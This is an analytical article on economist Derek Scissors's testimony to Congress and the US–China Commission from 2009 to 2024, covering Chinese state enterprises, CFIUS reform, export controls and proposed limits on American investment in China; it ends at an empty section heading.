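# Derek Scissors's testimony to Congress and the US–China Commission on technology and investment

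## The witness, the policy tools and his first testimony, 2011–2013

Derek Scissors is an economist who studies China and its trade and investment ties with the United States. Since 2009 he has testified repeatedly before committees of Congress and before the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (the Commission), which Congress created to study how trade with China affects national security. In 2011 he argued that markets should decide which American assets Chinese companies bought, unless there was a specific security reason to intervene. By the 2020s he was calling for bans on American investment in critical Chinese sectors. His statements of 2011–2013 are about oil companies, banks and steel mills, and the Chinese state that backs them, and do not mention artificial intelligence.

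In May 2024, Derek Scissors was a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, and chief economist of China Beige Book, a firm that surveys Chinese companies, according to his witness biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Derek Scissors* (2024). He wrote all his early testimony at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank where he worked before AEI. The House Rules Committee's biography, *Derek Scissors*, also lists a doctorate from Stanford, a job in international economics and energy at the Defense Department, and a term as a member of the Commission.

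He also compiles the China Global Investment Tracker, a public list of large Chinese investments abroad. It covers deals of $100 million or more since 2005 and excludes bonds. Construction contracts and failed deals are listed separately. As he explained in *Chinese Outward Investment* (2011), a Heritage report, he uses company data because national statistics are hard to compare. China's official figures record much of the money as going to Hong Kong, though most of it then moves on to other places. The $100 million floor makes little difference to the totals, but Scissors conceded that smaller deals matter within particular sectors. In technology, for example, the tracker would omit a Chinese fund's $20 million investment in a chip start-up.

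Testimony is only advice. Witnesses appear by invitation, according to the House Rules Committee's hearing notice, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics* (2023). They submit a statement and answer questions, but have no vote on what follows. The Commission also has little power to decide policy. Its mandate, printed with the record of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and U.S.-China Bilateral Investment* (2011), is to send Congress an annual report and recommendations, which Congress can ignore. Scissors speaks for himself at these hearings. AEI takes no institutional positions, according to the cover of Scissors (2023).

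Scissors had already testified before his 2011 statement on state enterprises. In February 2009, Scissors (2009), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, blamed the financial crisis chiefly on loose American monetary policy. In April 2010, he testified to the U.S. Senate for Heritage on China's exchange rate. Fuchs (2010), in *Currency Policy Won't Fix Chinese Trade*, reported that he urged senators to target Chinese subsidies instead. Hearing records list at least fifteen appearances through May 2024.

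| Date | Body | Title of hearing, panel or statement |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb 2009 | The Commission | China's Role in the Origins of and Responses to the Global Recession |
| 22 Apr 2010 | Senate Banking subcommittee | China's Exchange Rate Policy and Trade Imbalances |
| 30 Mar 2011 | The Commission | Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and U.S.-China Bilateral Investment |
| 15 Feb 2012 | The Commission | Chinese State-Owned and State-Controlled Enterprises |
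| 19 Jul 2012 | House Foreign Affairs | The Most Important Chinese Trade Barriers |
| 9 May 2013 | The Commission | Chinese Investment in the U.S.: Facts and Motives |
| 9 Jan 2018 | House Financial Services subcommittee | Evaluating CFIUS |
| 26 Apr 2018 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee | Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process |
| 11 Jul 2018 | House Foreign Affairs, two subcommittees | China's Predatory Trade and Investment Strategy |
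| 23 Jan 2020 | The Commission | Written testimony, Panel III |
| 4 Mar 2020 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Dangerous Partners: Big Tech and Beijing |
| 16 Dec 2020 | Senate Banking subcommittee | U.S.-China: Winning the Economic Competition, Part II |
| 10 May 2023 | House Rules | Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics |
| 18 May 2023 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression and Predatory Practices |
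| 23 May 2024 | The Commission | U.S. Outbound Investment Restrictions: Policy Design and Issues |

### Three tools and one chip

Suppose a small American company can make a chip that moves data far faster than any made in China, and a Chinese electronics group wants the technology.

The group can try to buy the company. Economists call this direct investment, which means creating a new business asset abroad or buying a notable stake in an existing one. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American assets for security risks. Before Congress widened the committee's reach in 2018, it reviewed mergers, acquisitions and takeovers that could give a foreigner control of an American business, and it could recommend that the president block a deal, according to *House Subcommittee Examines CFIUS, New Bipartisan Legislation Would Expand Authority*.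 Stakes too small to bring control were not covered. Portfolio investment means buying bonds, or buying a few shares on the stock market, with little ownership and no control.

If the owners will not sell, the group can import the chips, the design software, or the machines that make the chips. The company remains American-owned, so CFIUS has no acquisition to review. Export controls apply instead. These rules forbid transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require a licence to do so.

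The group can instead develop its own version at home. It hires engineers, founds a subsidiary in Shanghai and looks for capital. An American venture fund takes a quarter of the subsidiary, which is also direct investment, but from the United States into China. Later the subsidiary lists its shares and an American pension fund buys some of them, which is portfolio investment. American money has then helped to build the Chinese rival, although no American chip has been exported and no American company has been sold. Limits on outbound investment are meant for this case. Scissors did not ask for such limits in 2011–2013. He wanted Americans to invest more abroad and the country to maintain or extend its $3.5 trillion lead in global direct investment.

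### The closed Chinese market

Most of the early testimony concerns state-owned enterprises, companies that the Chinese government owns or controls. In *The Fall and Rise of Chinese State-Owned Enterprises*, Scissors (2011) argued that many foreign observers were wrong to read "non-state" in Chinese statistics as "private", a reading that put the private economy at 60 percent or more of the whole. In the 2010 figures for urban investment, which equalled 61 percent of China's GDP, he counted only domestic private firms and wholly foreign ones as truly private. Together they accounted for slightly less than 25 percent of that investment, while firms labelled simply "state-owned" accounted for 38 percent. The rest came from a mixed group, mainly limited liability corporations, which included subsidiaries of state giants such as Sinochem.

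A year later, in *The Fall and Rise of Chinese State-Owned Enterprises*, Scissors (2012) put the state's share at about two-thirds of urban investment and perhaps 50 to 55 percent of production. The investment figure adds up the shares of state-owned firms (33.7 percent), limited liability corporations (26.0 percent) and shareholding companies (6.3 percent). It depends heavily on how much of the limited liability corporations' investment is attributed to the state. In 2011 he had said that the state controlled the bulk of it, but in 2012 he counted all of it. If a third of it was really private, the state's share drops to about 57 percent, still a majority. The production figure is less certain, because he thought the official production data were useless and worked from employment instead, adjusting for the lower efficiency of state firms.

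Scissors thought China's large state sector became a problem for the United States because China protected it at home. In late 2006 China's cabinet, the State Council, reserved power, oil, telecoms and several other industries for state ownership or control. It also wanted state firms to become heavyweights in others, including cars, machinery and information technology. In his July 2012 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *The Most Important Chinese Trade Barriers*, Scissors (2012) counted 18 sectors that the state must lead.

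In those sectors, state firms cannot really fail. State banks make as much as 80 percent of their loans to state firms, at interest rates near or below zero after inflation. The firms often get land for free. When one is failing, the government typically merges it with another state firm, so competitors gain none of its customers. Chinese households pay for this through poor returns on their savings and higher prices for inferior goods.

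Scissors ranked the state enterprises' guaranteed market share above every other subsidy, because foreign competitors could not win that share even with better and cheaper products. Foreign banks and insurers held less than 2 percent of assets in their sectors, and the foreign share in oil and telecoms was trivial. He thought American exporters could compete only for what the state enterprises left over, not for a whole market of 1.3 billion people.

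For the same reason, he thought Washington was wasting its effort on the exchange rate. Beijing could raise subsidies to offset any change in the yuan. Cheap Chinese exports at least benefited American shoppers, while a closed Chinese market helped only certain Chinese firms. He expected little from the World Trade Organization, whose definition of a subsidy centres on financial contributions and barely covers rules that keep competitors out.

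Scissors had no estimate of how much business Americans were losing. He wanted the United States to independently measure Chinese subsidies, including regulatory protection, and warned that the first results would be inexact and controversial. The request was fair, but it meant he was asking Congress to make a harm a top priority when nobody knew how large it was.

Scissors proposed the remedies of a free trader. In February 2012 he asked Washington to make shortening China's list of "strategic" sectors its top bilateral economic goal, and to back the International Monetary Fund in steering Beijing away from managing the economy through bank lending. He also wanted lower U.S. taxes, lighter U.S. regulation, more trade and investment agreements, and an early review of whether U.S. antitrust law could cope with Chinese state firms. In July he suggested specific terms for a bargain with Beijing,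 saying that 51 percent state control should be enough in petrochemicals and that 75 percent in oil would be far better than 95 percent.

He also told the Commission that the United States should not compete with China on subsidies, raise trade barriers that hurt American households, or block Chinese investment for political reasons.

The weak point of Scissors's proposals is that they offered little obvious leverage over Beijing. He wrote that the Communist Party was so committed to state enterprises that only a decisive and extended American effort had a chance. In 2011 he had predicted that these firms would push back powerfully against the next Chinese reformer who pressed them. To overcome this resistance, he proposed presidential summits, regular high-level talks and, by July 2012, unspecified "appropriate legislation".

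### Chinese money in America

Scissors did not want China's subsidised giants kept out of the United States, even though he saw them as the problem in China. He explained why most fully in *Chinese Investment in the U.S.* (Scissors, 2013).

Part of the answer is that Chinese investment in the United States was small. The tracker listed 58 investments of $100 million or more from 2005 through 2012, worth about $50 billion, or 13 percent of China's worldwide total. The record year, 2012, brought $14.7 billion, less than 0.1 percent of American GDP. State entities supplied 86 percent of the money over the whole period, but they mostly spent it on assets that give a foreign government little leverage. Finance received the most, just over $20 billion, much of it from one sovereign wealth fund that bought before the 2008 crash and lost heavily. Energy was second with $11.4 billion, and technology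 received $2.5 billion.

He also thought the Chinese strategy was obvious and poor. Beijing openly sought resources, technology and national champions. Its planners kept adding new strategic industries without dropping old ones, until most investments could be called strategic and the label meant almost nothing. Purchases of metals fed industries that already had too much capacity. He argued that a country can catch up by buying foreign technology but by definition can never lead that way. He made one firm exception for advanced dual-use technology, which has military as well as civilian applications. He saw danger there and wanted a stronger CFIUS to guard against it.

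Technology investment was small partly because, as Scissors acknowledged in the same statement, the United States did not permit most of it. The low figure therefore can't show that Chinese buyers posed little threat to American technology, and it may instead show that the barriers worked. The point about catching up also offers limited reassurance, since a rival that draws level in a military technology is already a problem. Scissors admitted that the data were incomplete, too. Because the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which manages China's currency reserves, was so secretive, he thought it very likely had substantial hidden holdings, though the slim evidence pointed to real estate and diversification rather than dual-use technology.

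He therefore proposed that Chinese investors disclose indirect holdings voluntarily, and that Washington compel them only if they refused. He also wanted CFIUS to have clear authority to monitor indirect investment through domestic or foreign funds, with strict operating guidelines to keep it from becoming a trade barrier. He had wanted to extend its mandate since at least July 2011, when he proposed that it cover equipment supply contracts and be the only body able to reject a foreign deal.

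Scissors cared as much about predictability as about security. He complained that investors could not work out the rule, because a $440 million Chinese purchase of the car-parts maker Nexteer had gone through easily in 2010, while a $170 million minority stake in a plant for low-technology steel bars drew sharp criticism a year later.

In 2013 he also forecast that the $50 billion total would reach $100 billion within five years. This was cautious, since it required $10 billion a year, about a third less than Chinese firms had invested in 2012. There was also pent-up demand. By his count, 15 deals worth about $30 billion had fallen through or run into difficulty since 2005. His record on the direction of the money was decent. In July 2011 he had thought that the herd of state investors might turn to North America next, and in 2012 Canada and the United States were the top two destinations.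 The forecast depended on Washington continuing to let the money in. The tracker's totals through 2017, which would show whether he was right, arrived just as Congress was rewriting the rules for CFIUS.

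## Screening Chinese purchases and controlling technology, 2018–2020

Scissors's 2013 forecast of $100 billion turned out far too low. Chinese investment in the United States since 2005 had reached $170.4 billion by the end of 2017, according to his tracker. About $51 billion of that came in 2016, but even without that year the total was just under $120 billion.

By April 2018, Scissors was less worried about the total size of Chinese investment than about what Beijing wanted from it. In *Chinese Technology Acquisition Is Not About Investing In the US*, Scissors (2018) told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that Beijing had surprised Washington twice in 2015, by announcing the industrial plan Made in China 2025 and by accidentally setting off a rush of money out of China.

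China's central bank pushed the yuan down in August 2015 and again in January 2016, and companies and rich individuals rushed to turn their yuan into dollar assets. The rush had little to do with technology; expensive buildings were the quickest things to buy. Chinese buyers spent $15 billion on American hotels in 2016 and nothing in 2017, after Beijing cracked down on the biggest private spenders. Total Chinese investment in the United States halved in 2017.

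Scissors took Made in China 2025 more seriously than earlier Chinese industrial policy, which he had dismissed in 2013 because its planners called nearly everything strategic. In an answer recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Perspectives on Reform of the CFIUS Review Process* (2019), he told the subcommittee that Beijing was for the first time aiming its subsidies and its pursuit of foreign technology at advanced industries. He said China now meant to compete in fields where Americans had thought they were the undisputed leaders, and he named semiconductors as one with an obvious bearing on national security.

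### Why screening at home was not enough

Congress was considering two bills. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) would let CFIUS review more foreign investments. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) would give export controls on civilian goods with military uses a permanent legal basis.

Scissors began by noting that Chinese companies had openly bought little technology. Technology made up $51.1 billion, or about 5 percent, of the $1,044 billion that the tracker recorded worldwide from 2005 through 2017. Chinese technology purchases in the United States passed $10 billion in 2016, but $6 billion of that was for Ingram Micro, an IT distributor rather than a research or engineering firm. After a Chinese group took over the International Data Group in January 2017, the tracker recorded no American technology deal of $100 million or more.

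Beijing had plainly not given up on foreign technology, so Scissors concluded that it was getting the technology in other ways, through theft (including hacking) and through business outside the United States, especially in China. As an example of the second, he told the subcommittee that if Washington blocks a Chinese investment, the Chinese side can offer the American company a joint venture in China on very good terms and ask to see its technology for regulatory purposes, and CFIUS would have no say in the arrangement.

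Stricter screening at home would therefore push the rest of the problem abroad, where most of it already was. Scissors concluded that Washington could not control Chinese technology acquisition without restricting both American investment in China and ventures with Chinese partners elsewhere. This was a big change from five years earlier, when he had wanted Americans to invest more abroad.

The 5 percent figure is weak evidence for this argument because dollar value is a poor measure of technology. A start-up with an important design may sell for very little. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said at a January 2018 hearing that some important high-tech deals were too small for the tracker (House Committee on Financial Services, *Evaluating CFIUS*, 2018). He worried about Chinese-backed funds buying up "garage-size companies" in Silicon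 Valley. Scissors conceded in April that small purchases were a legitimate concern. Screening also partly explains the absence of large deals after January 2017. In 2017, for example, Washington barred the sale of the chip company Lattice Semiconductor to a buyer funded entirely by China.

Testimony at the January hearing also cast doubt on the claim about business in China. Representative Denny Heck asked Admiral Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, whether joint ventures and American investment in China had helped the Chinese military catch up. Blair said they had not. He said the main loss came from the penetration of defence companies inside the United States, because American firms were careful about what they took to China. Scissors agreed when Heck asked him, though he said he could not speak to the security side. He said he used to tell clients to stay out of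 China if they wanted to keep their technology, but that this advice no longer worked.

In April he said the primary technology threat was the coercion of American firms that wanted access to the Chinese market. He relied heavily on the Trump administration's Section 301 investigation, a trade inquiry into that practice. The two positions are compatible if Chinese agencies steal military designs in America while Chinese companies extract commercial technology in joint ventures. But Scissors gave no measure of how much technology moved by either route. The tracker shows only where technology was not being bought in large deals, so conclusions about other routes are inferences.

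### What he wanted changed in the bill

Scissors supported a stronger CFIUS and wanted it quickly, but he had several complaints about the FIRRMA bill.

Scissors thought the bill defined the "critical" technology, materials and infrastructure it would protect too vaguely for investors to know what to expect. He also disliked the phrase "countries of special concern", because everybody meant China and the phrase might also cover other countries. Kennedy liked the phrase. By April Scissors had accepted that naming China in American law was a bad idea, and he suggested a concrete test instead, such as whether the United States had an arms embargo on the country.

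Some people wanted the changes to expire after a set period. Scissors mocked this as assuming that Beijing would stop pursuing foreign technology in 2026. He also thought that without money and staff the changes would be "little more than posturing". CFIUS's growing caseload supported his point about resources. Heath Tarbert, the Treasury official responsible for investment policy, told the April hearing that filings had risen within a decade from about 95 a year to nearly 240. The share of cases that went on to a full investigation had risen from about 4 percent in 2007 to nearly 70 percent in 2017.

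Scissors's most unusual proposal was that CFIUS judge who controls a company by tracing its financing, since a company that borrows heavily from a Chinese bank is open to pressure even if no Chinese investor owns a share. He called the lawyers' argument over how large a stake amounts to control a distraction. Tracing financing would catch disguised buyers such as the one that bid for Lattice. It would also bring ordinary bank lending under suspicion, which is hard to reconcile with his wish for narrow and predictable rules.

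### Can a private company refuse the Party?

Scissors told both House hearings that private Chinese companies were no safer than state-owned ones on security grounds, though the difference matters economically because state firms get far larger subsidies. A private company has no independent court or press to turn to if the Communist Party orders it to hand over technology or Americans' personal data, and its executives depend on the Party for their freedom. He advised Congress to judge a purchase by its sector and ignore who owned the buyer, since a football club, for example, would be harmless whoever bought it.

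State entities dominated Chinese investment in the United States at first, but private firms accounted for almost 60 percent of it from 2010 through 2017. If Scissors was right, the growth of private investment was not a reason to be less concerned.

Gabriel Wildau, a consultant and former Shanghai bureau chief of the *Financial Times*, disagreed when he testified to the Commission in January 2020. He thought most Chinese companies were not even indirect agents of the state. Thousands of them wanted to serve customers, make money and stay out of politics. Those that listed shares in New York were often the ones without political support at home, because a well-connected firm could borrow cheaply from Chinese banks.

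Wildau and Scissors were partly answering different questions, Wildau about what companies want and Scissors about what they could refuse. Scissors had granted that a private firm might be well-intentioned today, but he worried about what the Party might demand of it in five years. Events in 2017 support his view of the Party's power. Beijing went after a few large private investors such as Dalian Wanda, others cut back in response, and the private share of Chinese investment abroad fell by the most on record. This shows that Beijing can stop private firms from spending, but not how often it orders them to pass on technology, and Scissors gave no figure for that. His argument justifies caution about a chip designer or a company with millions of medical records, but not much more.

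### What Congress enacted

The original FIRRMA bill would have let CFIUS review American companies' contributions of technology to joint ventures with foreigners, including ventures abroad. This was the most disputed part of the bill and the part closest to Scissors's argument.

Rod Hunter, a lawyer who had managed CFIUS cases at the National Security Council, opposed turning the committee into a technology control body. Technology transfer was the right issue, he told the January hearing, but "CFIUS emphatically is the wrong tool." The committee can only react to deals one at a time, and it was already struggling with about 240 a year. If it also had to vet licensing, joint development and even hiring, companies might move their research out of the country. Export controls, by contrast, set one rule for the whole economy. Kennedy also wanted American investment abroad left out of the bill.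 In April Clay Lowery, a former Treasury official, called the power over joint ventures the bill's biggest problem.

Kevin Wolf, who had worked on export controls at the Commerce Department, explained that under the alternative, officials would identify a sensitive technology and control its transfer by any route, whether a joint venture, a sale or a telephone call. Commerce already had an emergency procedure that could impose a control as fast as a rule could be written and published. The hard part was identifying which new technologies mattered, and he named artificial intelligence, robotics and driverless vehicles among those that foreign buyers were after. He also warned that lasting controls imposed by the United States alone would drive the work to its allies.

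Blair preferred an overlap because he thought export controls came too late for technologies that were not yet definable products. He too mentioned artificial intelligence. Scissors did not insist on CFIUS as the only instrument, but he pointed out that export controls had failed so far and said better ones had to be "actionable, not merely asserted as the superior option".

Congress largely followed Hunter, Lowery and Wolf. President Trump signed FIRRMA and ECRA in August 2018 as parts of the annual defence bill, and FIRRMA no longer included the joint venture provision. ECRA instead required the administration to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and required Commerce to control their export.

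Congress came closer to Scissors's position on his other points. It gave CFIUS power over some non-controlling foreign stakes in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It defined critical technologies mainly through existing control lists, which answered much of the complaint about vagueness. The new powers had no expiry date. Congress also authorised $20 million a year for five years, allowed filing fees and eased hiring. It did not adopt his financing test, and the phrase "country of special concern" remained in non-binding guidance.

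The outcome therefore depended on Commerce, for CFIUS as well as for exports, because the definition of critical technologies included whatever Commerce listed under the new mandate. In November 2018 the department asked for public comment on 14 broad categories, including artificial intelligence. In *Limits are Overdue in the US-China Technology Relationship*, his testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 4 March 2020, Scissors (2020) complained that in 20 months the government had issued draft regulations for only one technology.

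Scissors didn't name the technology, but it was probably software that uses neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, which Commerce had begun controlling that January through the emergency procedure Wolf had described. His count is a bit harsh because it leaves out five technologies that Commerce listed as emerging in May 2019, after agreeing on them with partner countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group. Even with those included, Commerce had controlled nothing in most of the 14 categories, and Scissors was right that the people who had promised to handle the problem through export controls had not yet done so.

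### Matching limits on capital

On 23 January 2020, Scissors testified about American investment in China at a Commission hearing called "China's Quest for Capital". In *More Important than Financial Gain*, Scissors (2020) argued that neither the CFIUS reform nor the recent growth of the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, directly addressed American capital going to China. He saw no sense in blocking a technology export and then letting Americans pay for China to develop the same technology.

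He made five recommendations:

- Chinese companies that refuse to meet American disclosure rules should lose their American stock market listings, after a warning.
- The State Department should publish a list of Chinese entities that have broken American law or helped to suppress human rights, and brokers should attach a warning to funds that may hold them.
- Technology controls should come with restrictions on both direct and portfolio investment.
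- Washington should ban all exports to the United States by confirmed repeat beneficiaries of stolen technology, and all American investment in them, with criminal penalties.
- In the longer term, Washington should consider investment and trade limits as a response to Chinese subsidies.

In March he explained the principle behind the third recommendation more generally, telling the senators that capital "is a partial substitute for technology" and that each technology restriction therefore needs a capital restriction of about the same strength. A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip can spend money on developing its own.

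Witnesses at the Commission hearing disagreed about whether American money makes a difference to China. David Loevinger of the asset manager TCW said that foreign purchases of Chinese bonds in the year to September 2019 equaled 2 percent of the credit extended to China's households, government and non-financial companies. With shares included, foreigners supplied about 3 percent of all financing (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2020). American money was only part of that, and if it left, money from London or Singapore would serve China equally well. Wildau added that China saves enough to finance its own very high investment and still export capital.

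By Scissors's figures, Americans' direct investment in mainland China and Hong Kong doubled from $105 billion at the start of 2010 to about $210 billion by 2019, which he called unimpressive and not vital to China financially. American direct investment in mainland computers and electronics totaled $10.7 billion at the end of 2018, about 0.2 percent of China's fixed-asset investment in that year alone, even by the lower World Bank figure he preferred.

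He replied that China needed foreign capital because it had wasted so much of its own. Outstanding credit had risen from 143 percent of GDP at the end of 2008 to 262 percent in mid-2019, while growth kept slowing. But a government that can waste this much money can also fund a few chip companies if it considers them a priority. His evidence about foreign currency is stronger. China needed dollars for imports and for projects abroad, and its official reserves had fallen by $900 billion since 2014, though they still stood at $3.1 trillion.

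Both critics, though, mentioned an important exception that their totals don't show. Loevinger said that foreign finance did matter to private Chinese companies, because the state-dominated banks underserve them. Wildau said that companies raise money abroad when they can't get enough at home, and he excluded direct investment from his claim that China is self-sufficient. A young technology company may well be in this position, and an American investor with a large stake can bring advice, contacts and technical knowledge as well as money. Scissors himself had said that direct investment mattered chiefly because it could transfer technology. His premise is therefore fairly strong for a venture fund backing a chip start-up, but weak for a pension fund buying shares in a large listed company from another investor, because the company receives no new money.

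In either case, other countries could still provide the money. Scissors acknowledged this in March, saying that Washington would have to press its allies not to finance restricted technologies, "possibly" with a clear threat. Loevinger also wanted joint action, but he warned that using access to American finance as leverage too often would encourage others to build alternatives to it.

Scissors was less convincing on China's likely response. He wrote in January that there would "of course" be no retaliation, because Beijing had just promised in a trade deal not to require technology transfer. He may have been ironic, since he told the commissioners the same day that nothing in that deal mattered.

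In both statements, Scissors also moved further away from punishing companies one by one. He told the Commission that sanctions should target the behaviour, because the Chinese state could close a sanctioned firm and open another. In March he criticised the Entity List for covering only exports from the United States, which encouraged companies to produce elsewhere, and urged senators to think about whole supply chains and industries. American business had a lot to lose from that approach. Majority-owned American affiliates in China had sold $86 billion of computers and electronics in 2017, and American exports of semiconductors and related equipment to the mainland reached a record $9.8 billion in 2019. Scissors did not yet say which industries a capital restriction should cover or how large an investment had to be to count. In January he had told the Commission that he was "not advocating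 for any specific action".

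## The case for restricting American investment in China, 2021–2024

By March 2021 Scissors was a member of the Commission and questioned witnesses instead of testifying. At a hearing that month on American capital in China, he said nobody could be serious about China policy without being serious about American investment there. He asked Zachary Arnold, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whether anyone had sorted American holdings of Chinese shares and bonds by industry. Arnold could not name such a breakdown offhand, according to the transcript in the Commission's *Hearing on U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021).

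Other commissioners were already debating what to do about American investment in China. Michael Wessel asked whether Washington should stop all new investment until China reformed. Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School thought it not unreasonable to restrict investment in companies the government had formally named as security threats, but she did not want officials to shield investors from ordinary political risk. Alex Wong suggested that investors report risky deals before making them, in "kind of a reverse CFIUS process". That year, the Commission recommended a mechanism for screening outbound investment. Scissors later called his time as a commissioner a "brief stint", and by May 2023 he was a witness again.

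### Stop helping first

On 18 May 2023, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee asked four witnesses, including Scissors, how to respond to Chinese economic coercion, such as Beijing's restrictions on Australian wine and coal. Members had drafted bills to help the countries that China targeted. Scissors supported the idea but thought it did not address the underlying problem. He argued that if Americans put $200 billion of new money into China in the same year, the United States would still be helping China on balance. In his written statement, he said the first step, curbing the flow of American money and technology to China, is "painfully obvious, yet remains untaken."

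Scissors thought the United States could easily afford to restrict investment in China. At the end of 2021, American wealth was $146 trillion and Chinese wealth was $85 trillion, the largest absolute gap on record.

Alon Raphael, who runs the Californian chip-equipment maker FemtoMetrix, told the same hearing that three former employees had taken thousands of files and set up a copycat company in China, Weichong Semiconductor. FemtoMetrix was suing them. Scissors pointed out that Americans could still invest in Weichong during the lawsuit, and that nobody had to warn them about it. In 2020 he had objected to Americans funding technologies that China could not import from the United States. At the hearing, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression* (2023), he extended this objection to technologies that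 Chinese companies could not buy in America. He wanted the restrictions written into law because executive orders "die off".

Scissors also criticized the Commerce Department's October 2022 chip controls, which restricted exports to China of advanced semiconductors and the equipment and software for making them. Seven months later, the department still had not issued a final version. South Korea was exempt while Washington negotiated with it, which he said undermined the purpose of the controls. He added that Commerce, under both Trump and Biden, had first ignored and then set aside its duty under the 2018 law to control "foundational" technologies. David Feith, a former State Department official on the same panel, was more hopeful and thought the chip rules could foil China's plans for advanced manufacturing, but only if they were diligently enforced.

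### Where the money goes

Scissors made his fullest case a year later, on 23 May 2024, in *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing*, a statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission included in its *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). He began by arguing that American taxpayers were subsidising semiconductor factories at home while American investors were free to fund state-backed rivals in China. If Congress asked how much those investors had put into such companies, he said, Treasury would probably have no data.

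Scissors exaggerated when he wrote that there were "no restrictions at all" on American money helping China. In its last weeks, the first Trump administration had restricted investment in companies it linked to the Chinese military, and Treasury still kept a list of such companies. But the restriction covered only the publicly traded securities of companies on the list.

The data were poor mainly because of offshore financial centres. When an American fund buys shares in a Cayman Islands holding company whose whole business is in China, Treasury's monthly figures count the purchase as an investment in the Cayman Islands. The Caymans were the top destination for American portfolio investment in those figures at the end of 2022, with $2.56 trillion, although Scissors put the amount that stayed there at close to zero. Once a year, economists at the Federal Reserve work out where the money in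 the offshore centres ends up. The largest share comes back to the United States, probably for tax reasons, and the second-largest goes to China.

With this correction, American holdings of Chinese and Hong Kong securities rose from $516 billion in 2016 to $1.4 trillion in 2020, then fell to $1.17 trillion in 2021 and $910 billion in 2022. Most of the rise happened during Trump's trade war with China. Scissors had told the House subcommittee, "I really would like someone to declare a trade war on me." American direct investment was only $215 billion at the end of 2022, including $126 billion in the mainland. Some of the nearly $700 billion recorded in Caribbean islands may also have been Chinese.

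Scissors still rated a dollar of direct investment more highly than a dollar of portfolio investment. But he thought portfolio investment had become the bigger concern because it had changed perhaps 50 or even 200 times as much.

This argument depends on how much of the rise was new money. Holdings also grow when share prices go up, which by itself gives Chinese companies no cash. Scissors compared the holdings with the Shanghai stock index, which rose barely 10 percent from the end of 2016 to the end of 2020, while American holdings rose 166 percent. In 2021 and 2022 the index fell 11 percent and the holdings fell 34 percent. He concluded that Americans had sent large sums and then withdrawn them.

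The Shanghai index is a poor yardstick because it leaves out Alibaba and Tencent, two of the Chinese companies best known to foreign investors, whose shares trade in New York or Hong Kong. Scissors told the commissioners that American holdings probably fell mainly because popular Chinese stocks crashed after Beijing attacked them. His written statement had stressed withdrawals instead. Some new money surely went in before 2021, but his figures don't show how much, and nobody had published which industries received it. The evidence therefore supports his demand for better data much more strongly than his claim that hundreds of billions of new dollars went into China.

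### Seven recommendations

Scissors asked for the following:

1. Treasury should publish American portfolio investment in China by sector every year, counting money where it finally goes, and publish the totals every quarter.
2. Commerce should publish more detailed sector figures for direct investment, and find out whether it too can trace money through the offshore centres.
3. Congress should write a list of three to six critical sectors into law and review it every two to four years. It should ban all American investment in those sectors that may assist China, wherever the companies involved are located.
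4. If Congress can't agree on a list, it should apply the same ban to every activity for which Washington has denied an export licence in the past five years, or for which CFIUS has barred foreign investment in the past ten.
5. Deliberate evasion should be a crime, whatever the nationality of those involved. Repeated accidental violations should bring a fine equal to the largest transaction that broke the rules.
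6. Licences could replace outright bans, but only if the Defense Department takes the lead in granting and enforcing them.
7. Congress should provide enough money and staff for whatever system it chooses.

In his spoken remarks, he wanted "more like ten" prohibitions to begin with. He may have been counting narrower activities than in the written list, but he did not say so, and later in the hearing he returned to four, five or six.

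Scissors also declined to name the sectors. He admitted that he had changed his mind over the previous five years. Congress had recently been obsessed with 5G telecoms, while he had missed the importance of biotechnology and still did not know which parts of it to restrict. He thought everybody agreed on advanced computing. He considered artificial intelligence too broad a category and wanted the Defense Department to say which AI capabilities worried it most. This is a sensible way to keep a list up to date, but it leaves Congress with the hardest task, choosing the sectors. He had seen earlier attempts at a short list fail as people kept asking to add sectors.

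The fourth recommendation could be much broader than the third, because five years of licence denials might cover far more than six sectors. Scissors told the commissioners that export controls covered "a pretty big yard" and that he did not want to start by banning investment in everything under those controls. Commerce and CFIUS also keep most of their decisions confidential, so someone would have to publish the resulting list before investors could comply with it.

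### What a ban would cost

Scissors expected the cost of restrictions to be trivial. The Shanghai index was lower in April 2024 than in January 2010, while the S&P 500 had risen from 1,100 to 5,000. Keeping Americans out of Chinese shares would have made most of them richer. Even in a case he considered absurdly pessimistic, where a ban stops half of the 2017–2020 increase in investment and investors lose 3 percentage points of return on that money, he put the loss at not much more than $3 billion a year.

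The arithmetic is correct only for a single year's increase. Holdings rose by about $860 billion over the four years, or $215 billion a year. Half of one year's rise is about $110 billion, and 3 percent of that is about $3 billion. Half of the four-year rise is $430 billion, which at 3 percent gives a loss of about $13 billion a year. His conclusion still holds, since $13 billion is about 0.05 percent of American GDP.

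Commissioner Cliff Sims asked why Wall Street's numbers were so much bigger. Scissors answered that those numbers counted falls in the market value of Chinese companies, which are only paper losses until someone sells. He added that returns in China had been worse than in America over almost any period. But he accepted that a serious ban could lower the share prices of exposed American technology and financial firms for up to a year.

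The cost of restricting direct investment was harder to estimate, because even a small cut could reduce the sales of American subsidiaries in China for years. Scissors thought many of those sales would disappear anyway, because Beijing meant to replace foreign technology companies with Chinese ones. He suggested that new American investment in semiconductors could fall to zero by 2027 as Chinese factories produced more than the market needed.

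### Objections to a ban

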